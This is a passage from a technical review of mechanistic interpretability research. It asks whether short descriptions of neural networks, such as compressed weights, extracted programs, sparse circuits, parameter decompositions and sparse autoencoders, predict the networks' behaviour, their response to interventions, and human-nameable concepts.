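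The results depend heavily on the method of compression. Compressing the raw weights with bzip2 is almost as uninformative as counting the parameters, because the file size barely changes during training. Rounding the weights first reveals the rise and fall in compressed size in some cases, but not in addition and subtraction networks trained only with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The rise and fall became clear when DeMoss and colleagues also simplified the weight matrices, which roughly halved the compressed size.

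Compressed size is therefore a better guide than parameter count here, but the comparison is one-sided because the parameter count never varies. A fairer test would compare how well the two measures predict errors on new data across networks with different numbers of weights. Neither study did this. DeMoss and colleagues note that language models tend to improve as they get larger, so a low parameter count would often be a bad sign.

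Compressed size can also give a guarantee about new data, at least in principle. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity or, in practice, its compressed size. For addition, the networks trained on 20% of the 12,769 questions, so n is about 2,554. The square root is less than 1 only if K is below about 5,000 bits. Even the lookup table with the repeats removed takes 45,087 bits. So compressed size can follow a network's progress without being anywhere near small enough to guarantee its accuracy.

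### When the shortest description is a shortcut

Both Watanabe's result and this guarantee assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. When the source changes, a preference for short descriptions can select a rule that fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, studied this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. Besides its shape, each digit had a colour that was related to the answer in the training data, and every image had a watermark that could be too. The colour and the watermark were unreliable clues because their relation to the answer depended on where the image came from.

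In the two-part MDL sum, the bits needed to correct a rule's predictions grow with the number of images, while the length of the rule stays the same. These invented numbers show how the preferred rule can change:

| Rule based on | Bits for the rule | Bits per image | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 20,000 | Total for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.6 | 650 | 12,050 | 120,050 |
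| Shape | 2,000 | 0.3 | 2,300 | 8,000 | 62,000 |
| Watermark | 20,000 | 0.1 | 20,100 | 22,000 | 40,000 |

The colour rule has the smallest total with 1,000 images, the shape rule with 20,000, and a long list of watermarks with 200,000. Only the shape rule would still work if the colours and watermarks changed.

Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately, one from colour to shape and one from shape to watermark. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time to see which the networks relied on. Across the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable clue, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

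More training data therefore helped in the first case, where networks trained on too little relied on colour. It hurt in the second, where networks trained on too much gave up a dependable rule for a more complicated one that fitted the training data better. Choosing the shorter rule would have been a mistake in the first case but would have kept the dependable rule in the second.

Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it, not from file size. They added up the extra bits the network uses to predict labels before it has finished learning. The images were partly artificial, and each candidate rule used only one kind of clue, but the study shows why the two claims need separate tests. Someone who knows that a network classifies digits by colour could predict its answers on recoloured digits very well, including the wrong ones.

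### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

The second claim requires a replacement that someone can compare with the network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) produce such replacements automatically in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In their version, one operation selects earlier positions in the input, and another averages the information found there. Others transform the result at each position and turn it into scores for the possible outputs.

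The researchers first translate the whole network into a program. The translation is exact if the network still works with a fixed linear step in place of each normalisation step, which rescales the activations. However, the program has a separate variable for each route information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers then remove parts that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple standard ones, such as "look at the previous position".

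They measure the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. They regard 90% or more as a success and keep the shortest program that reaches it.

They applied this to small transformers trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. Some of these also worked on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens and some did not. For each task, the researchers selected the network that coped best with longer inputs:

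| Tasks | Networks that worked on longer inputs | Of these, short program found | Networks that did not | Of these, short program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Every network with a short program also generalised to longer inputs, which links the two claims. Task difficulty could explain some of this link, because a task with a simple solution may be easier both to learn properly and to describe. But it probably does not explain all of it, because the random seed and the stage of training also affected whether a network generalised and whether the researchers could extract a program.

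The clearest result about size comes from two networks that find the most frequent character in a string. The literal translation of the one-layer network into code had 56 lines, and that of the four-layer network had 16,201,616. After pruning, both became equivalent three-line programs that count the characters and output the most common one. Program length therefore depended almost entirely on the network's architecture until pruning made it reflect what the network had learned to do.

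When Huang and colleagues found no short program, that did not always mean none existed. For brackets nested to a limited depth, their method worked at depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3, because changing the normalisation steps disrupted that network. For networks that failed on longer inputs, they also tried to find programs that matched the networks' behaviour only on the input lengths used in training. This worked for some networks, but for others they still found no short program, even on inputs the networks handled well.

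The researchers also varied how strongly they penalised length, to see how match accuracy changed with the number of lines. A shorter program is not a better predictor in this setting. If the assumption about normalisation holds, the full translation matches the network exactly. A program that only just counts as a success can disagree with the network on one input in ten. The short program's advantage is that a person can read it, and in the successful cases it is only slightly less accurate.

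A program with few lines can still take many bits to write down, because a single line can contain a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens, or a small neural network that the method could not replace with anything simpler. The program for sorting has one of each. The researchers worked out what its neural network does by inspecting its outputs for a sample of 12 inputs.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program of this kind, because its training data are so varied. They suggest it might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they have not tested this.

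### Programs from transformers designed to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to turn into a program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weights to Code* with their Discrete Transformer. By the end of training, each attention head copies a single number from somewhere in the input, and each small MLP usually takes only two numbers as input. The researchers check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent number. They then search for a formula that matches each MLP, and combine the results into a Python program.

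The extracted programs had perfect accuracy, to two decimal places, on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their accuracy on the other four was 99% for adding binary numbers, 98% for checking whether brackets balance, 67% for a division task and 2% for a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. On five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, the typical error was below 0.01.

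This success rate is partly due to the choice of tasks. The researchers left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rule could not be written with the operations available to their formula search. The accuracy figures also compare the programs' outputs with the right answers rather than with the networks' outputs. So we can't tell from the 2% alone whether the program misdescribed the network or the network never learned the task.

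Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the network while keeping the task the same. These are some of their results for adding the last two numbers in a sequence, with three training runs for each design:

| Layers | Heads per layer | MLPs per layer | Successful runs | Lines of code | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 | none | 0.316 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 22 | 0 |
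| 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 52 | 0.0000008 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 85 | 0.00014 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 64 | 0.184 |

A network without attention heads fails because it has no access to the previous number. Once a network has the parts it needs, adding more mostly lengthens the program without making it more accurate. For example, several heads may copy the same number, and the program then adds up fractions of it. The 85-line program does the same job as the 22-line one and is more accurate than the 64-line one. For programs like these, the number of lines mainly reflects how much redundancy is left in the network.

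A program's size also depends on how it is written. One extracted program works out whether two binary digits, x and y, differ. As printed, it has 19 lines, with coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56. Algebra software reduces it to x + y − 2xy, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

### Comparing programs that are equally accurate

To find out whether size itself matters, we need to compare programs of different sizes that match the network equally well. If two programs give the same outputs on every input tested, they predict the network equally well on those inputs. Their difference in size can then matter only on other inputs, or to a person who has to use the program.

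Zhang and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They removed the least important terms from the output of their programs and measured the error again. The program for adding the last two numbers shrank from 34 lines to 28 with no change in error, and the program for subtracting them shrank from 33 lines to 22 while its tiny error fell to zero. They also trained large networks with a penalty on unnecessary outputs. The programs for three tasks shrank from 78 lines to 22, from 85 to 42 and from 96 to 34, and their errors all stayed below 0.01. This second comparison is less clean because the penalty also changed the networks.

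Neither experiment tested whether the shorter program would do better on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues used inputs longer than those in training, but they also used inputs of those lengths to extract the programs. The high match accuracy therefore doesn't show that the programs would predict the networks' behaviour on even longer inputs.

Programs can also be about the same length and equally accurate but work differently. In a task that simulates a spring, the Discrete Transformer normally calculates each output y from the two previous outputs and the current input x:

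yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues hid the two previous outputs from the network, it learned an equivalent rule:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Each rule has three terms, so length gives no reason to prefer one as an account of a particular network.

The closest thing to a test of whether smaller programs help people predict a network's behaviour is the apartment-price experiment described earlier. People who saw a model's weights predicted its output better when it had two features than when it had eight. Nobody has run a similar experiment with programs extracted from transformers, so we don't know how much a reader gains from having 22 lines instead of 78.

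## Does a smaller program respond to interventions as the network does?

The 72-bit program "(a+b)%113" predicts the answers of a network that adds modulo 113, but it doesn't predict what happens when a researcher removes one of the network's frequencies. Deleting a character from the program doesn't reproduce the effect of that removal. For example, deleting the 3 gives "(a+b)%11", which adds modulo 11, and nobody would expect the ablated network to do that.

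The sine-and-cosine account does make such predictions. If the network's five frequencies carry equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the strongest wrong answers score 2.59. Removing a frequency takes one of the five cosines out of every answer's total:

| Frequency removed | Score of the right answer | Best score of a wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| 20 (not in use) | 5 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
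| 14 | 4 | 2.54 | 1.46 |
| 52 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.76 |

Removing frequency 52 cuts the right answer's lead by more than two-thirds. The right answer still has the highest score in every row, so accuracy alone would not show the effect. The calculation agrees with what Nanda and colleagues observed in the trained network.

People worked out the parts of this network by hand. For larger networks, researchers use a computer search. If they set it to reward only a small number of parts and a close match to the network's outputs, the parts it finds may not respond to interventions as the network does.

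### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, introduced the idea of writing the weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. Storing each part as a full set of weights would take as much memory as another copy of the network, so stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one pieces of individual matrices. It tested these pieces by removing random combinations of them. Researchers tried both versions mainly on toy models. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to all of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model.

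The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. An attention matrix in this model has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, a column and a row of 768 each. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for networks with more mechanisms than dimensions. A leftover term makes up any difference between the sum and the original matrix, and training keeps this term small.

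A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token. It assigns a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, removing all or part of it should not affect the output. To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. When g is 1, m is also 1, whatever r is. When g is 0, m equals r, so the subcomponent can be present, absent or anything in between. The altered model should give nearly the same output as the original for every choice of r.

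Nobody can try every choice, since even 100 subcomponents, each present or absent, give about 10³⁰ combinations. The stochastic version draws the values of r at random. The adversarial version also runs a search that changes r in small steps to make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the subcomponents to withstand it. Its training objective has five terms. Two penalise errors under random and adversarial removal, two penalise subcomponents for mattering on many tokens, and one keeps the leftover piece small.

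The requirement covers every combination because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once. But removing either one alone changes the score, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

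### A short description that is only a lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample to show why a weaker requirement would not be enough. We can illustrate it with a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, 6. We split the weight into three parts, 6, 6 and −6, which add up to 6. We declare that the first part matters only when the input is 1, the second only when the input is 2, and the third never. Keeping only the part that matters gives 6 for an input of 1 and 12 for an input of 2, as the network does. The description for each input now has only one part, but we learn nothing about the network from the split.

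The same trick works at any size. For every datapoint, someone can build a component that reproduces the network's output on that datapoint, then add one more component so that the total equals the original weights. For the network that adds modulo 113, this would mean 12,769 components, one for each pair of inputs, and naming the right one would take only 14 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could build these components without looking inside the network. The components form a giant lookup table, which would not work on new inputs.

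The requirement that any combination of parts be removable rules this out. In the small example, the second part is supposed to make no difference when the input is 1. But if we remove only the third part and leave the second in place, the output is 12 instead of 6.

We could also detect the trick by counting the bits needed to store all the components, because the dictionary grows with the dataset, as it does for an SAE with an entry for every activation. Counting only the components used on each input would miss it, because that count is one, the lowest possible.

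The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a model that contains both sets should give roughly the right output on both inputs. Researchers could in principle start with single inputs, move on to behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the whole model. This wouldn't work with the lookup table, because combining two explanations makes both fail.

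### What happened in the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token. The model's dimensions imply that these 205 contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights that the method split up. The roughly 10,000 in use contain 15 to 38 million numbers, so they take about as much space to store as the original weights. The network that estimates causal importance is far larger, with about 540 million weights by its stated dimensions. The description is therefore short only in that few subcomponents matter at a time.

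The researchers measured how well the model predicts new text when they keep different subcomponents. A lower loss is better:

| What they kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover pieces | 2.72 |
| The important ones and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only those with a causal importance above 0 | 2.94 |

With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues could have improved this figure by making it part of the training objective. They say an almost perfect match would then be trivial to achieve, but it would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the model's computation.

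They also removed supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the most harmful way an adversarial search could find. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and increases as their predictions diverge.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
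| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming the usual natural-logarithm units. After 20 steps, the altered model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160 steps, its predictions were much worse than random guesses, although the search had altered only parts that were not supposed to matter.

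The description is the same in every row, with about 205 subcomponents per token, so we can't judge from its length how well it predicts the effects of removals. It predicts the effects of random removals fairly well but fails badly when a search picks removals to make it fail.

### Is full robustness too much to ask?

Bushnaq and colleagues think that their decomposition should be more robust and that a better method could achieve this. But they argue that complete robustness may be neither necessary nor desirable. On a given input, a network may have many unused mechanisms that each add a little noise to the result. Suppose 50 unused mechanisms each add 1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 1, so they cancel out. A search that removes only the 50 that subtract will raise the score by 50. Requiring robustness to such searches would rule out short descriptions that most people would accept.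 Small errors cause a similar problem for proofs about networks.

To limit this, the researchers make the search use the same values of r for every text in a batch. It then has to find ablations that cause damage on many inputs, which is more likely to reveal a systematic flaw. The search found the divergence of 40.2 under this restriction, using a batch of 128 texts, so we can't dismiss it as noise on a single input. But the search still had tens of thousands of values to adjust, and some of the damage may come from tuning them to those texts.

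Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging a description by the removals people will want to make. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter in texts about biology. The description is good enough for this purpose if the model still behaves normally on everything else. Such an edit is unlikely to remove the particular combinations of subcomponents that an adversarial search finds. In an editing test, they changed one subcomponent by hand, and the model's predictions of emoticons changed as they intended.

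This standard is sensible for editing but less reassuring for someone who wants a complete account of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a description without the unused mechanisms is only mostly faithful, and say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

### Training networks to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

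They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 or less, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, the nonzero weights between them. The search held every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation.

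Circuits with the same loss were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model (one without the restriction on its weights) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit and kept the rest of the model. Performance on the tasks dropped sharply, so the circuits seemed to be necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines how the string ends. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

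Researchers used a circuit for closing lists to make a prediction they could test on the full model. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list lies inside another list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. In a very long list, this average should become too small, and the model should leave out the second bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something real, although the researchers changed the input and not the network.

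Gao and colleagues tested whether intervening on a sparse model could predict the effect of intervening on a dense one. They trained a sparse model together with translation layers, which convert its activations into those of a dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used the translation layers to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction.

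The number of edges in a circuit differs from description length. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits for individual tasks became smaller. But the larger model has a longer description, because specifying which weights are nonzero takes more bits. If the model has ten times as many possible weights, each nonzero weight takes about 3.3 more bits to locate.

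Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They also say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability and that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces a network's inner values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

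### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives evidence for these concerns. The researcher trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and searched for circuits for three tasks. Gao and colleagues' main result held for two of the tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was less pronounced.

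The researcher then searched for a circuit that does a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

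The sensible circuit is smaller, which is somewhat reassuring, but finding a circuit for the nonsense task suggests that the search can create behaviour as well as find it. In a model with 10,000 nodes, for example, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30, so the choice can carry up to 291 bits. Sorting the nonsense task's ten names into two groups takes only 10 bits. A circuit's node count leaves out the information used to choose the nodes.

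Other circuits worked differently from the model they came from. In the full model, an attention head finds the name in the sentence by attending mostly to it. In the circuit for "he" and "she", the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only channels that respond almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

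The most direct evidence comes from sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model can't rely on this shortcut, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, which means they used the shortcut.

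These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they misdescribed the model. The researcher concludes that the flaw is in the search method, not in training sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up to Gao and colleagues' work, finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

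### How the removal method changes the circuit

The criticism does not fully apply to Gao and colleagues' own circuits, because the researcher set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average. Zeros usually gave much smaller circuits, which looked like an improvement at the time. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. The researcher now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. A commenter on the post, however, had generally found in their own experiments that averages gave smaller circuits.

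Another reason the circuits were so small is that the model rescales its activations before it produces an output. When a search removes most of the nodes, the total signal weakens and the rescaling step amplifies what remains, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. When the researcher fixed the amount of rescaling at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On sentences where both names had the same gender, fixing the rescaling made the circuits more accurate for a larger model and less accurate for a smaller one.

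The post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways ablation experiments often differ. A commenter on the post argues that the choice of ablation determines which task the circuit explains. Setting the nodes outside the circuit to their average over sentences of the same kind preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name, so the circuit only has to explain which name it is. Setting them to zero removes this information, so the circuit also has to explain why the next word is a name. A circuit's size therefore means little unless we know what values replaced those of the nodes outside it.

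A commenter on the criticism of sparse circuits, who had worked on parameter decomposition and had seen similar failures, thought that with enough nodes to choose from, a search can get almost any result by removing nodes that cancel out. The commenter proposed choosing the nodes to keep and then letting an adversarial search decide which of the others to remove. A circuit that depends on one particular combination of removals would fail this test. The commenter added that the test would also make it unnecessary to fix the rescaling, but that the adversarial search needs restrictions so that it doesn't exploit noise.

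### Networks with few active neurons

Researchers can limit how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that a feature that is only occasionally active can still be connected to most other features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model with this limit on active neurons to test interpretability methods. It has five layers, each with an MLP of 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active on any token.

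For a story that begins "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Korznikov and colleagues found that 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability when they set all the others to zero. Setting only those 11 to zero reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and for 14 of them, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability. The median was 12.

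One of the 11 neurons seemed to represent hunger. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is a stronger test than removing the other neurons, because the explanation predicted which words would become less likely.

But the search for these circuits is open to some of the same objections. Korznikov and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on one word in one sentence, and set the rest to zero all at once. Their search had much less freedom, though, because at most 40 neurons are active on each token, or about 400 over a ten-word prompt. They did not report adversarial removals, or tests of whether a circuit found for one sentence works on similar ones.

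Their model also gives an example of a smaller program whose parts don't match the original's. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's 8,192-neuron layers, and it reproduced the layer's output with an error of about 8%. But each neuron in the copy combined the roles of roughly 150 original neurons, and each original neuron's role was spread over about 20 neurons in the copy. One neuron in the copy, for example, responded to parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. Korznikov and colleagues didn't compare the effects of removing neurons from the two versions, but removing a single neuron from the copy would probably disturb many of the original's functions at once, so the copy would be a poor guide to interventions on the original.

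### Descriptions of equal length

If a short description were enough to capture a network's parts, two descriptions of the same length should capture them about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues were able to test something close to this because they had a known answer to compare with, their model's neurons. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer. Both use a few active entries from a large dictionary, but the SAE reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicts it from the layer's input. Each dictionary had 8,192 entries, with eight active at a time.

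On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between each neuron's contribution to the output and the closest dictionary entry averaged 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The SAE was large enough to match every neuron exactly, but it did not learn to. The transcoder's output was also more accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. But the transcoder had to imitate the computation and not just its result, which probably explains much of its advantage.

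A program that imitates a network's computation may also fail to predict how the network responds to interventions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a type of transcoder whose entries can contribute to several layers. In a toy model whose mechanism is known, these transcoders turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations. The explanation matched the model's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps, so it could not be used to predict the effect of intervening on one of them.

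The same method can also have circuits of different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a finding that larger language models can need more components to carry out the same method. They compare models by their inner activations rather than by circuit size. They alter parts outside one model's circuit, which should leave its method unchanged, and check whether the altered versions have activations similar to those of another model. They tried this on 600 small transformers that used six known methods to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Comparing activations distinguished the methods, although the outputs gave little indication of which method a model used because all the models were at least 96% accurate.

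So far, size seems to track causal response only to the extent that the search for a small description tests interventions. Even then, the description may fail under interventions stronger than those tested. Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial removals because decompositions trained only on random removals failed under adversarial ones, and a longer search for adversarial removals can still break the new version. The researcher who criticised weight-sparse circuits proposes adding a measure of faithfulness to the search and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. This would show how much of the 16-fold difference remains when a circuit must also work the same way as the full model.

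## Does a smaller program contain concepts that people can name?

"Starts with S" is a good concept to test because it is easy to check against a word list, and a language model that can spell has to represent something like it. If short descriptions of networks tend to contain concepts that people can name, an SAE trained on such a model should have a latent that is active on every word beginning with S and on no others. Researchers have found latents that come close, but these do not activate on some words beginning with S, which people would not guess from a sample of the words that do activate them.

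### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, that identify a word's first letter. For each letter, they used labelled words to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a single direction in the model's activations. They compared the probes with the closest latents in SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the same model. In every SAE, the latents did worse on average than the probes.

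In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on a typical token, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words it detects), is 0.81 out of 1. But the latent does not activate on "short", although a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it.

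Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. The pattern it adds to the activations contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's pattern does. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers deleted the "starts with S" direction from its pattern, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

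Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. They distinguish it from harmless splits, where people can easily recognise and combine the separate latents. One SAE, for example, had one latent for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l". Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, at higher rates in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents.

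### How absorption shortens the description

Suppose one signal is present in 25% of inputs and a second is present in 5%, always together with the first. If each signal has its own latent, and each latent has a strength of 1 when active, the average total strength is 0.30. Now suppose the second latent's pattern also includes the first signal, and the first latent stays off whenever the second is on. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average total strength falls to 0.25.

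Chanin and colleagues proved that in this kind of case, every step towards absorption reduces the sparsity penalty without affecting the reconstruction. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed version even though it had one latent available for each signal. When the signals occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them correctly.

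Absorption also saves bits. In this invented example, an SAE has 16,384 latents, so it takes 14 bits to name one. Some S-words, including "short", have their own latents and make up 30% of the S-words in a text. The table leaves out the bits for each latent's strength.

| | "Starts with S" is active on every S-word | "Starts with S" is off when the word has its own latent |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for "short" | 28 | 14 |
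| Bits for an S-word without its own latent | 14 | 14 |
| Average bits per S-word | 18.2 | 14 |
| S-words that the latent detects | 100% | 70% |

The code saves 4.2 bits per S-word on average by dropping "starts with S" wherever it is redundant. As a result, the latent now detects only 70% of S-words. If it has no false alarms, its F1 score is 0.82, so it still looks like a good detector.

A different code would remove most of the incentive. The sender could state once that "short" implies "starts with S", which takes about 28 bits, enough to name both latents. The receiver could then fill in "starts with S" whenever "short" appears, without being sent any more bits. After two uses, the rule has saved as many bits as it took to state, and the general latent stays complete. The hierarchical codes proposed by Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same kind of dependence. The incomplete concept saves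 so many bits because the usual way of counting adds bits separately for every active latent.

### Which SAEs recover concepts?

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether this comparison predicts how SAEs perform on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. They scored the SAEs on eight measures.

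One of these is a revised absorption score. Chanin and colleagues relied on removing latents, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model has by then moved the first-letter information to another position in the text. SAEBench instead measures how much of the "starts with S" direction comes from the main latents and how much from others. If the main latent supplies a quarter of it on some word and other latents supply the rest, the score for that word is 0.75. The score therefore includes cases where the main latent is only weakly active. Two studies of compressed language models, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), also use this score.

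The usual comparison was a poor guide to how well SAEs recovered concepts. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed the activations best of the seven types, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents at the same time, came fifth. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures. These five included absorption and sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a labelled category such as a profession or a language.

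The oldest design, the ReLU SAE, had the worst reconstruction scores but the best sparse probing scores when more than 200 latents were active. That lead may not mean much, because the sparse probing scores all fell within a narrow range, while absorption scores differed much more. The ranking also depends on the model. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on a related test, removing a false association from a classifier, but not in the smaller model.

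Karvonen and colleagues also report how the scores changed with the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents:

| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | Automated label scores | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | Better | Better | More, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| More active latents | Better | Often worse | Less |

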